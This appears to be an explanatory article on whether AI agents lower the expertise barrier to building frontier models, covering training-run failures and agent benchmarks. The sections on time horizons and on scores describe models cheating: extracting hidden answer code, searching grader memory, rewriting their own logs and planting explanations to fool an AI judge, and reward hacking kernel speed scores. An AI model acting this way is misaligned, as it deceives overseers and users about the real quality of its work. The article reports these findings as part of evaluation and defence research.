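# AI agents for machine-learning engineering and the talent barrier to building advanced AI

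## Why expertise limits who can build advanced AI

Large language models are the most capable AI systems in wide use, and a handful of companies, called frontier labs, train the best ones. These labs depend on a small pool of people who can write training code, keep a training run going for weeks across thousands of chips, and choose which experiments are worth the money. The talent barrier is the limit this scarcity places on who can build advanced AI.

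AI agents now do part of this work. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, writing and running code and reading the results. The scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, a memory and a procedure for trying and comparing solutions. According to the *Technical primer* published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2026, agents at AI companies write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Researchers disagree about how this affects the talent barrier. Some expect agents to make the expertise easy to obtain, and others think judgement and unpublished know-how will stay scarce. Still others think computing power determines who can compete, whatever happens to talent.

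### How developers make a frontier model

Frontier labs keep most of their methods private, so the fullest public accounts of building models come from elsewhere. *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents how the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence built six models, the largest with about 375 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Although the university is not a frontier lab, its models went through the same broad stages.

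Pre-training comes first and takes most of the computing power. The model receives text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict the next one. After each batch of text, software adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. The K2 flagship was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and multilingual text. A developer can seldom afford to repeat a run of that size to test other settings, so the K2 Team used small experiments to fix the main ones beforehand. It fitted a rule for how the learning rate, the size of each adjustment, should change with the size of the model, and it chose the blend of data by predicting benchmark scores at full scale. Once the large run starts, the work shifts to spreading the model over many chips, keeping those chips busy, and monitoring the run.

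The K2 Team then trained the flagship on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, a stage it calls mid-training. During this stage, the amount of text the model could handle at once grew from 8,000 tokens to 512,000.

Post-training improves the model at the tasks people want it to do, largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task in an environment, such as a search engine or a simulated customer, a checking program scores the outcome, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The K2 Team trained five specialised versions of its flagship model this way, including one for search and one for scientific reasoning, and merged them into one model. Much of the human effort goes into the environments and checkers, because a checker with a loophole rewards the model for exploiting it.

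Developers evaluate the model throughout the process to see whether a change helped and whether any abilities have got worse. The K2 Team, for instance, found in testing that its merged flagship model had trouble with unfamiliar scaffolds, so it added a final round of training on demonstrations to address this.

### What the people do all day

Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) divides the work by phase of the research cycle rather than by training stage, and gives as a reason that people write experiment code at every training stage. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, modelled its scheme on O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and sorted more than sixty tasks into six phases. Envisioning's _O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) lists the phases as decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

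One idea, a change to the blend of pre-training data, would pass through all six:

- Decide: a research lead chooses to spend scarce experiment time on the blend and not on, say, a new architecture.
- Design: a researcher plans a set of small runs from which to predict the result at full scale.
- Build: an engineer writes the code that filters and mixes the text.
- Run: engineers watch the runs, catch trouble and get them back on course. Epoch AI also puts here the upkeep of the machines and of the service that delivers finished models to users.
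- Analyse: the team works out whether a better score came from the better blend or from something duller, such as test questions that leaked into the data.
- Communicate: someone writes the memo that the next decision will rest on.

Labs usually divide these tasks between research scientists and research engineers. According to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the scientists form hypotheses, design experiments and allocate compute, while the engineers handle coding, debugging, monitoring and data collection, though the roles overlap in practice.

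The clearest evidence of how researchers spent their time before agents became useful comes from Owen (2024), who interviewed eight researchers and engineers for *Automation of AI R&D*. Four had worked on large models at frontier labs or on leading open models. Six participants stressed that choosing the problem and planning the work were extremely important, but said these took little dedicated time, while engineering and debugging took a great deal. One expected to need about five rounds of debugging to implement a fairly complex method, and another described painstakingly keeping a spreadsheet to organise training jobs. All eight expected automation over the following five years to affect implementation rather than forming hypotheses or interpreting results. The sample is small, but the later dispute centres on the split these participants described between a small amount of decisive judgement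 and a large amount of laborious engineering.

### A training run that goes wrong

During pre-training, engineers watch the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token and falls slowly in a healthy run. *K2-Horizon* reports that the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555 of one phase of the flagship model's pre-training. Guessing at random among the roughly 250,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary would give a loss of about 12.4 on the usual scale, so the model briefly did worse than chance.

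An engineer who sees such a spike first has to decide whether to act on it. Half of the flagship's spikes in the first phase of pre-training lasted four steps or fewer. When the same team trained an earlier model, *K2-V2* (2025), the engineers let a narrow spike pass, but after a cluster of wide ones they rolled the run back, restarting it from a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before the trouble began. After a jump to 18, engineers need to roll back and also find the cause.

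Faulty hardware is one possible cause of a spike. Chips sometimes return wrong results with no sign of error, which engineers call silent data corruption. According to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), it accounted for 1.4% of the unexpected chip interruptions when Meta trained Llama 3, and Google reported cases every week or two while training Gemini. Restarting from the checkpoint is an easy first test, because a temporary fault is unlikely to recur at the same step. A permanently damaged chip can fail there again, so the engineer also moves the job to other machines. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports the same spikes on several supercomputers with three generations of chip, which ruled out hardware as the cause.

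Training data may cause some loss spikes. *TokenSmith* (2025) reports that the developers of OLMo, an open model, inspected the batches that preceded their spikes and found sequences that repeated the same strings of tokens. Google's engineers met roughly 20 spikes while training PaLM (2022). According to *COPUS* (2026), they responded by going back about 100 steps and skipping the batch associated with the spike. But even if skipping a batch removes a spike, the batch may not be the cause. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) found that a small subset of tokens produced most of the height of a fast spike. Skipping those tokens removed the spike but left the model worse trained, and the paper found no systematic pattern in the tokens that a filter could use.

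The remaining possible cause is the learning rate. If each nudge is too large, the parameters overshoot and the loss rises sharply. Lowering the rate is the obvious test, and Meta's engineers did it when their OPT model became unstable. But a lower rate can also stabilise a run when the instability has a different cause. The chemistry team found that a much lower rate stopped its spikes but slowed the learning and left a higher final loss. The team also couldn't trace the spikes to any particular piece of data. It eventually solved the problem by changing the order of operations inside the network and a setting in the optimiser, the software that computes the nudges.

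After the K2 spike, the run restarted from step 199,500, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked there again, which makes a passing hardware fault unlikely. When the engineers went back to step 196,000, the run passed through the same stretch without spiking. If the replays used the same batches in the same order, as resumed runs normally do, a bad batch alone cannot have been the cause. A combination of that data and the model's state at the time is more likely. More spikes came a few hundred steps later, and the automatic monitor restarted the run from one checkpoint more than forty times before a rollback to an earlier checkpoint got it through. The K2 Team had deliberately left the monitor without a guard against such loops, so that repeated failure would bring in an engineer to decide how far back to go.

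A smooth loss curve is also weaker evidence of a healthy training run than it seems. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that corruption from faulty chips often leaves the loss looking normal, though in extreme cases the same class of fault makes the run diverge.

### Why such people are scarce

Few places offer practice in large-scale training. Owen's participants who worked on small experiments barely mentioned running them as a separate task, whereas those directly involved in large-scale work described it as a serious challenge. The K2 runs mostly fit this pattern. Four of the six models needed at most 1.2 rollbacks per 100,000 steps, while the flagship needed 13.8 in its first phase. Size is not the whole explanation, since one small model, with 7 billion parameters, needed 3.9. Still, someone who has only trained small models has probably seen fewer of these failures, and has never had to resolve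 one while a very large cluster sat idle.

Much of the knowledge is also unpublished. The K2 Team observes that even developers who publicly release a model's parameters rarely release the data, intermediate states and decisions behind it. One of Owen's participants said that much of the job was dealing with problems in large computing clusters, which a typical research paper would leave out. Some of this know-how is held outside frontier labs. *AI System to Model Innovation*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes smaller companies as incubators of tacit knowledge. The K2 release makes an unusual amount of this know-how public by including training logs, code and data.

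Learning by failure also uses a lot of compute. The flagship's deepest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, or about 140 billion tokens of training at its batch size. The damage was limited because the team had a good checkpoint to return to. The builders of BLOOM, an open model from 2022, had an earlier attempt that kept diverging (the loss climbed and would not recover) through many tries and many techniques. *Understanding Training Loss Patterns* attributes this mainly to a low-precision number format and data full of garbage. After the team changed both and added a stabilising layer, the full run had a single spike. The team went through a string of failed runs to learn a lesson that can now be written in a sentence.

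### Talent, compute and data

The talent barrier is easy to confuse with two others that keep newcomers out, compute and data. Compute is the most visible. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, a frontier lab, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Part of any such budget goes to experiments rather than the final training run, so a lab with more compute can also test more ideas. The data needed includes text, demonstrations and environments for reinforcement learning. Access to data depends partly on talent and compute, since a developer with enough skill and chips can generate training text. The K2 Team's pipelines produced roughly 10 trillion tokens of it.

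The talent barrier is whatever would keep a newcomer from training a model comparable to a frontier lab's even if it had all of that lab's chips and data. A newcomer with a thousand tireless expert engineers but no chips would have cleared the talent barrier and still have no model. AI agents might put newcomers in a similar position.

### What it would mean to match a frontier lab

Claims that a small team with AI help could "match" a frontier lab may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

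The most modest claim is that the team could do the engineering work of the lab's staff, writing the training code, finding the bugs and keeping the training runs going. Agents' scores on such tasks are directly relevant to this, but they do not establish what model the team would produce, because a team with superb engineering may have the budget for only a small run.

A team might also try to reproduce the model a frontier lab had a year or two ago. This gets easier over time as methods spread and chips improve. In tests of hacking ability in 2026, AISI found that two recent open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download), GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Both open-weight models come from Chinese companies with large technical staffs, so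 the result shows how fast a well-staffed follower can catch up on one kind of task. It is much weaker evidence of what a team of ten could do.

Equalling the lab's current best model is far harder, because the lab keeps improving its models and its own researchers have agents as well. Toner and colleagues report that these researchers often use new models before the public can. Matching a model on one benchmark is also not enough. The K2 flagship beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra on a test of tool use, but its developers say it falls short mainly in expert-level scientific reasoning, and by November 2026 OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra.

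The number of developers able to build a dangerous system matters for catastrophic risk because each one could make a fatal mistake. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each developer had an independent 1% chance per year of losing control of a system or letting it reach someone who intends mass harm. The chance of at least one disaster in a year would be about 5% with five developers and about 39% with fifty. Real developers are neither independent nor equally careful, and the leaders may run into new dangers first, but more developers still means more risk. This includes developers who trail the leaders, since a model that was dangerous when a frontier lab built it is no safer when someone else rebuilds it two years later. The case for wider access is that it spreads the technology's benefits and lets more people examine it. Toner and colleagues warn that if the best systems inside a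 few companies pull far ahead of what the public can see, outsiders will find it harder to help manage the risks, and those companies will gain more power relative to everyone else.

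## The view that agents make the expertise cheap

The most hopeful view for newcomers is that the talent barrier is already falling. Instead of recruiting people who have spent years training large models, a new developer could rent or download a model with most of their skills and run as many copies as it could afford.

Few people hold the view in so pure a form, but several researchers have come close to it after watching agents work. In 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, ran an agent on his own model-training script. He thought he had already tuned the project fairly well by hand and was surprised that the agent still found improvements, according to the news article *Karpathy agent portends AI final boss battle*. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* that agents can shift part of the bottleneck from expert engineering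 towards compute. They work at Weco AI, which makes a research agent called AIDE. In *SINGULARITY-BENCH*, Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested agents on six parts of building AI systems, and suggest that the best may have the skills to take full charge of AI development.

### What the argument rests on

The argument starts from the claim that most of the work is well-specified, meaning that it has a stated goal and a score that a program can check. Examples include reaching a lower loss in the same training time and serving a model to more users per chip. Owen's interviews make it plausible that such tasks take up most of the hours worked, but less plausible that they account for most of what makes a project succeed.

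An agent with a checkable score can try an idea, read the score and drop the idea if it failed, so it needs less of an expert's instinct for which ideas to skip. Developers can also use the same kind of score as the reward when they train the agent's model with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and notes that labs have targeted both fields and that software can easily check the answers. Much of machine-learning engineering is also easy to check with software. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose results are harder to check.

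The remaining claim is that once a model has a skill, the skill can spread without limit. A human expert takes years to train, works on one thing at a time and may leave for a competitor. A model's skill is stored in its parameters, which are a file, and each extra working copy needs only the compute to run it. An employer could not find a thousand engineers to hire for a single day, but METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, launches about a thousand runs to evaluate one model, six for each task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these runs should in theory finish in a day, though breakdowns and checking usually stretch the whole evaluation to a week or two.

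Scaffolds spread as easily as models, because a scaffold is only code. But both spread only if someone releases the files or rents out access, and labs do not release everything they have.

### How an agent searches for a better solution

The procedure inside these agents is simpler than their results might suggest. AIDE, which Weco AI originally designed for machine-learning engineering, keeps a tree of candidate solutions, each one a script that can run. Srikanth and colleagues describe a pared-down version that starts from existing code and a metric to optimise:

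1. Draft: the model writes a new approach to the problem, such as a different kind of network for classifying images.
2. Run: the scaffold executes the script, and a further call to the model reads the output and extracts a score or an error.
3. Debug: if the script crashed, the model gets the error message and writes a repaired version.
4. Improve: the model takes the highest-scoring script so far and changes something in it.
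5. Stop: when the budget runs out, the agent hands in one script of its choice.

Each new script is added to the tree as a child of the script it was based on. In this version, the agent always extends the best script so far. On one programming task, nearly every solution descended from a single early draft. A good engineer would worry that the agent may use its whole budget refining a mediocre idea.

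Karpathy's system, called autoresearch, is simpler still. The person writes a file of plain-English instructions about what to explore and which limits to respect. According to Data Science Dojo's *Karpathy autoresearch explained*, the agent reads that file and the 630-line training script, which is short enough to read in full. It then edits the script, trains a small language model for five minutes, and checks the validation score and peak memory use. The score is the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it has not trained on, so lower is better. If the score improves, the agent saves the change to the project's history; otherwise it restores the previous script. Garry's List's *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab* singles out the fixed five minutes as the clever part. A larger network may learn more from each step but completes fewer steps in that time,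 so the score shows whether the larger size helped overall.

Suppose the script starts at 1.000 bits per byte. The agent raises the learning rate and gets 1.012, so it undoes the change. It widens the network, but the chip runs out of memory, so it undoes that too. Then it corrects an optimiser setting and gets 0.997. It keeps this version and compares later changes against the new score. At five minutes a run, the agent can do 12 runs an hour, or 576 in two days. Mentat's *autoresearch* reports that Karpathy's agent made hundreds of edits in roughly two days on one rented chip and kept about twenty. If the agent used all 576 runs, about 3.5% of its ideas worked. At an illustrative rental price of $3 an hour, the chip cost $144, or about $7 for each improvement, not counting the cost of the model that wrote the edits.

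A 3.5% success rate would be too low for most researchers, but it is acceptable for the agent because a bad idea costs only 25 cents. This reasoning does not apply to ideas that need a large cluster for a week to test, because each failure would cost far more.

### Keeping the best of many tries

An agent that tries hundreds of changes and keeps those that raise the score will also keep some that scored better by chance, because two training runs rarely end with the same score. Suppose an agent makes 500 edits that have no effect, and the scores scatter at random around the starting value. The first edit has a one-in-two chance of beating the original run, the second has a one-in-three chance of beating both earlier runs, and so on down to 1 in 501 for the last. Those chances add up to about 5.8, so the agent would report about six improvements without having improved anything. Its final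 version would appear to score about three standard deviations better than average.

Karpathy's agent kept about twenty changes, far more than luck alone should produce on these assumptions, though luck could account for a few. The standard remedy is to rerun the winner or grade it on data the agent never saw. Both take extra compute but little expertise, so for well-specified tasks the problem weakens the case that agents make expertise cheap but doesn't refute it. The problem is harder to fix when the data meant to be hidden from the agent isn't fully hidden.

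### Seventy-five Kaggle competitions

Kaggle is a website that hosts machine-learning contests. Entrants get training data, submit predictions for a hidden test set, and win medals if they place high enough. *MLE-Bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turns 75 past contests into a test for agents, with tasks ranging from predicting taxi fares in New York to spotting melanoma in photographs. Kaggle does not release its hidden test sets, so the researchers split the public training data into new training and test sets. By default, an agent gets 24 hours and one mid-range chip per contest, and teams report the average of at least three attempts. The main score is the share of contests in which the agent's predictions would have earned a medal.

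In October 2024 the best agent, AIDE running OpenAI's o1-preview model, won medals in about 17% of the contests, or about 13 of them. In February 2026 Disarray, a system that combines four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, reached 77.8%, or about 58 contests.

Disarray's entry has a tick in the "Known Leakage" column, which means that the people who submitted it have noted that it uses leaked test answers. Chan and colleagues list four contests, 5.3% of the benchmark, with files that give answers away. In one, the agent has to predict which requests for a free pizza succeeded, and a field in the data names the person who gave the pizza. Even if Disarray won medals in all four contests only because of the leaks, it would still have medals in about 72% of the benchmark's contests without them. The known leaks therefore explain only part of its lead over the best entries without a tick,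 MLEvolve and PiEvolve, which both reached 61.3%.

However, the column is self-reported, and it would not include a leak that nobody has found. The safer figure is 61%, which is still more than three times the 2024 result. MLEvolve reached 61% in 12 hours instead of 24, and its code is public.

The models may also have seen winning solutions during training. Some of the contests date from 2013, and Kaggle winners often publish their methods, so a recent model's training data probably includes descriptions of them. This would be a serious objection if the question were how inventive agents are, but it matters less for the talent barrier. A newcomer who needs a good image classifier does not care whether the agent invented the method or remembered it, and much of an expert engineer's work is applying known methods competently. The objection is more serious for work that requires unpublished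 methods.

Some of the gains on the leaderboard came from better models and some from better scaffolds, and neither required the user to know more machine learning. AIDE's medal rate rose from 8.6% to 17.1% when OpenAI's o1-preview replaced GPT-4o inside the same scaffold. Famou-Agent, running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 43.6% in October 2025, and its second version scored 59.6% on the same model two months later.

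### Experts and agents on the same research tasks

A Kaggle contest that needs only one chip is far from the work of a frontier lab. RE-Bench, which Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR published in 2024, is closer. It has seven research-engineering tasks, such as making a program for a graphics chip run faster. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts at these tasks from 61 human experts.

The best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had a total of two hours per task. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. At the time, this was good evidence that agents worked fast but gained little from extra time, whereas people used it to understand the problem.

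Newer models do far better on the same tasks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page compiles pass rates from METR's published logs:

| Model | Average pass rate on RE-Bench |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (newer version) | 9% |
| o3 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |

These results are pass-or-fail, while the comparison with experts used a continuous score, so the 97% does not establish how far above or below a person with 32 hours Opus 4.6 would score. It does leave almost no room for the pass-or-fail version to separate stronger models. With only seven tasks, odd results can also appear. GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, scored only 25%, although it is newer than GPT-5. The human data include only about ten attempts per task, which can support a fourfold difference more easily than the experts' narrow lead at eight hours.

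### How long a task an agent can finish

METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, places very different kinds of tasks on one scale by how long they take people. METR hires skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt the tasks. For most tasks, it uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It then runs an agent on the tasks and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that gives the agent's probability of success at each task length. The time horizon is the length at which that probability is 50%. An agent with a 12-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person 12 hours, though when it succeeds it typically finishes several times faster than a person.

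The horizon has grown quickly. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, drawing on METR's data file, gives about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR's current fit has the horizon doubling about every 129 days. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a researcher who had since joined METR wrote that software engineering forecasts made on 14 January 2026 already felt much too conservative a month later.

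METR can no longer measure the strongest models well. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. METR added longer ones, but only 5 of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives METR's estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

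METR (2026) had a different problem evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if the cheating runs are discarded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of these figures robust. A user who buys engineering by the hour would use the 11.3-hour estimate, since an exploit in place of a solution is worth nothing to them.

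Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours at a 50% success rate to about 70 minutes at 80%, and a 50% success rate may also seem too low to run a project on. Defenders of the view can reply that a project with an automatic score can run the agent again. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed 97% of the time.

But attempts by the same model are not independent. METR looked at GPT-5 on tasks close to its time horizon of just over two hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts can help only with the mixed third, so on these figures success would level off at about two-thirds however many copies ran. This qualifies the copying argument, because a thousand copies of a model provide a great deal of labour but all have the same gaps, unlike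 a thousand engineers.

*How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that labs train their models on the kinds of task METR uses, many of which are machine-learning and cybersecurity exercises. It also argues that the range of task lengths that mattered most at the time contained only 14 tasks, so one or two extra successes could change the estimate a lot. The objection about sample size is fair, and METR's wide confidence intervals are consistent with it. The objection about training is a reason to doubt that the trend extends to other work. It is a weak objection to the claim that machine-learning engineering is getting cheap, because training models to do that engineering is how it would become cheap.

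METR cautions that its contractors start with no knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who knows the code might need much less time. Agents also do worse on messier tasks, and worse still when people judge the whole result rather than only whether it passes the tests.

### Building the systems behind an AI model

Zhou and colleagues test the view more directly. Each of their six tasks covers one part of building an AI agent, from pre-training to running a cluster. Agents start from a bare-bones codebase without internet access and have between 4 and 12 hours. Most tasks come with four high-end chips, and the cluster task with sixteen. The researchers then compare each result with an established human-built system on the same hardware. They ran 11 agents, built from seven models and two scaffolds. Anthropic's Claude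 Opus 5.5, running in the company's own scaffold, Claude Code, did best:

| Task and measure | Human-built reference | Reference score | Opus 5.5 score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-train a small model (perplexity, lower is better) | OLMo 2 recipe | 14.17 | 12.77 | 1.11 |
| Mid-train a model to prepare it for reinforcement learning (accuracy) | PRISM recipe | 0.175 | 0.319 | 1.82 |
| Train a coding agent by reinforcement learning (share of tasks solved) | Miles | 0.539 | 0.533 | 0.99 |
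| Build software to serve a model (simulated income per chip-hour) | SGLang | $8.18 | $11.52 | 1.41 |
| Build a coding scaffold (average task score) | Claude Code | 0.438 | 0.468 | 1.07 |
| Run 28 models on a cluster (speed targets and completion) | Dynamo | 0.460 | 0.510 | 1.11 |

The six ratios average 1.25, and the model calls cost $425. Mid-training accounts for more than half of the margin over the human systems, and the other five tasks average about 1.14. Opus 5.5 did well on mid-training partly because it took 97% of its training text from worked reasoning, whereas five of the other agents picked mixtures that did worse than an equal share of every dataset. The other ten agents averaged 0.60 overall, so in this test only one or two of the best models had the skill.

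The comparison favours the agents in one respect, because a general tool such as SGLang has to serve many models on many machines, while Opus 5.5 could build its software for one model, one machine and one pattern of use. Zhou and colleagues did not give a human team the same target and the same twelve hours, so the result does not show that an expert would have lost. There was also only enough chip time for little more than one run of each task per agent, so the scores partly reflect chance.

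Most of these reference systems are free to download, so a newcomer could score about 1.0 without an agent, and the direct gain from the best agent is the 25%. Zhou and colleagues' result matters more as evidence of skill. An agent that can write a competitive serving system from a naive starting point can probably also adapt one to new hardware or repair it when it breaks, work for which a small team would otherwise need a specialist. But the tasks were small. The pre-trained models had between one and two billion parameters, and nobody had to keep thousands of chips working together for weeks, where problems like the loss spikes in the K2 flagship's run can arise.

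### What a person still adds

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) covers a different kind of building, with seven tasks in which the builder must create agents that do business work, such as checking supplier invoices or turning recorded customer calls into structured records. The builder has to interview a simulated business user, who explains the details only when asked, then write the agent and submit it for testing on new data.

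Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code had the best result, 59.1%. A model builds each agent three times, each test item gets the lowest of its three scores, and one unusable build makes the score for the whole task zero. The figure therefore measures how far a customer could rely on the model, and a typical build would score higher.

The human baseline is more informative, despite its size. Two people attempted each task, with a soft limit of four hours, and they could use Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8. Srivastava and colleagues set their scores beside those of Opus 4.8 building alone:

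| Task | Two human attempts, with AI help | Agent alone, average |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier invoices | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Customer calls | 0.45, 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Compliance review | 0.43, 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Slides | 0.43, 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Airline service | 0.56, 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Customer database questions | 0.51, 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Banking service | 0.09, 0.21 | 0.09 |

Because the people had an AI assistant, the comparison is a rough measure of what a person adds to an agent. Across the seven tasks, the human attempts average 0.58 and the agent 0.54. The difference is small, and two human attempts per task are too few to measure it precisely. On customer calls, for example, one person scored 0.45 and the other 0.74. The gap widens if only the better human attempt at each task counts, which raises the human average to 0.66. The agent's average also overstates its performance because it leaves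 out failed builds.

Agents seem close to people at writing the system but further behind at finding out what it should do. This gap does look real, because it concerns the process as well as the final score. People drew out 83% of the requirements that the business user was holding back, while the best model drew out 65%. On invoices, both people scored 0.99, while the agent's builds averaged 0.72 and varied widely.

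### An agent that improves its own scaffold

If agents could also design better agents, the expertise needed to build them would become easy to obtain too. Srikanth and colleagues tried this with AIDE², a system with two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on machine-learning, algorithm and scaffold-design tasks with a fixed budget. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code and keeps the new version only if it scores higher on data the research agent cannot see.

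In eight days the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco AI's production agent, which took two years of human work, scored 0.749. The final agent also matched or beat the production agent on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, a subject that the tasks used for selection did not cover.

A good engineer might have made several of the changes. The starting agent always extended its leading script, while the final version divides its effort among five strategies, from cautious edits to aggressive rewrites. It gives more turns to strategies that have worked but still tries the others. Every five steps, it continues the best script so far under a different strategy to avoid getting stuck on one line of improvement. It passes the model a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history, which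 cut a typical prompt to about a seventh of its size on MLE-bench and left money for more attempts.

The eight days of computing drew on the two years of expertise rather than replacing it, because the outer-loop agent that proposed the rewrites was the production agent itself. People also chose the tasks and the grading rule. Two further runs of the same procedure accepted only two and four rewrites. Noise is part of the difficulty, since one lucky grade can make a worse agent the starting point for all later rewrites.

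Srikanth and colleagues also checked whether an improved agent was better at making improvements, as it would have to be for the process to accelerate. They put an agent from halfway through the main run in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the production agent, with three runs each. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, and the researchers call the result inconclusive. Still, the improved scaffold is code, so anyone with a copy can run it without repeating the eight days that produced it.

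### When the score itself is wrong

Every result so far depends on higher scores reflecting real improvements. Srikanth and colleagues tested this with short programs for graphics chips. The agents optimised each program's speed in isolation, and the researchers then put the programs into real training runs to see how much of the gain remained. They found reward hacking, a better score without a matching real improvement, in 55% of cases for the starting agent and 32% for the final one. The drop is encouraging because nobody had selected for it, but the final rate is still high.

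Zhou and colleagues tried to break their own benchmark by having AI models devise ways to cheat and another model carry them out. Some attacks worked on all six tasks. In one, the submitted code searched the grading program's memory for the answers. Adding an AI judge to inspect the work did not solve the problem, because some agents rewrote their own logs or planted innocent explanations for the judge. These agents had been told to cheat, but in an informal run another agent broke the rules unprompted. The researchers then built a stricter testing system, which caught every attack they report. Designing it took expertise, but a newcomer would only have to install it, so in this case the copying argument applies to the safeguards too.

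It works less well when the job is new and no tested score exists. In Srivastava and colleagues' experiments, the agents could write their own tests and use them to improve their builds. These tests had a median of only 7.5 examples, and 65% of builds soon reached a near-perfect score on them. Over a set of builds by Opus 4.8, scores on the hidden tests rose by an average of 3.2 points, but a team with nobody able to write a better test would have seen only the agent's own grades, which rose by 16.9.

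## The view that judgement and unpublished know-how stay scarce

Karpathy's agent found improvements that he had missed. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* quotes him as calling the changes real but not yet "novel, ground-breaking" research, and reports his impression that agents feel "cagey" on open-ended ideas. The changes that worked included new constants in the optimiser and even new random seeds, which set a run's random starting point and can improve that run's score without revealing anything about training.

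People who expect expertise to stay scarce accept that agents can do most of the engineering, but argue that engineering was always the replaceable part. In their view, frontier labs lead because their staff know what to try and when to distrust a result, and because the labs have unpublished training recipes. A newcomer would lack that judgement and those recipes even with a thousand agents.

### What agents might lack

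Researchers often call the skill of choosing well "research taste". *TastyBench*, a post on LessWrong, associates it with open-ended decisions where there is no obvious way to find the right answer. It distinguishes strategic taste (choosing the problem) from tactical taste (choosing how to attack it). Interpreting results also takes judgement, because a bug can produce a good score and a sound method can score badly with the wrong settings.

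In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay in AI as Normal Technology, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan use Amdahl's law to argue for the importance of judgement. Under this law, the parts of a process that haven't been sped up limit the speed of the whole. If agents do half of a project a hundred times faster but the other half takes as long as before, the project finishes only about twice as fast.

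The argument is weaker if judgement takes little time, as most of Owen's interviewees said of choosing a problem and planning the work. If only 5% of the project stays at human speed, the same calculation gives a speed-up of nearly 17 times. The better argument is that a few hours of good judgement may decide whether months of engineering are worth anything, because a team that picks the wrong idea gains nothing from testing it quickly.

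### Two questions from unpublished papers

Benchmarks with automatic scores can't settle this, because whoever designed the scoring has already decided what counts as success. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead ran what they call a shadow evaluation in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an agent the central question of a strong paper that was not yet public, so the agent could not look up the answer. The researchers who wrote the paper, who had spent months on the question, then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

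One of the two papers was about whether a language model's personality traits can be separated, measured and adjusted by changing its parameters. The other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data, without raising an alert when the data have changed harmlessly. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question in an open scaffold called OpenClaw, with six days, $3,000 for model calls, further credit for renting chips, and access to the open web. It could also send its drafts to AI reviewers.

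The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. People had to patch a bug in OpenClaw and supply things such as login details, but they did none of the engineering for the research itself. Before the experiment, nine of 11 collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

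On a scale from 1 to 6, the graders gave the personality paper a 2 and the alarm paper a 1, both clear rejections. But they thought the agents' opening hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas. In the alarm project, the agent tested a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

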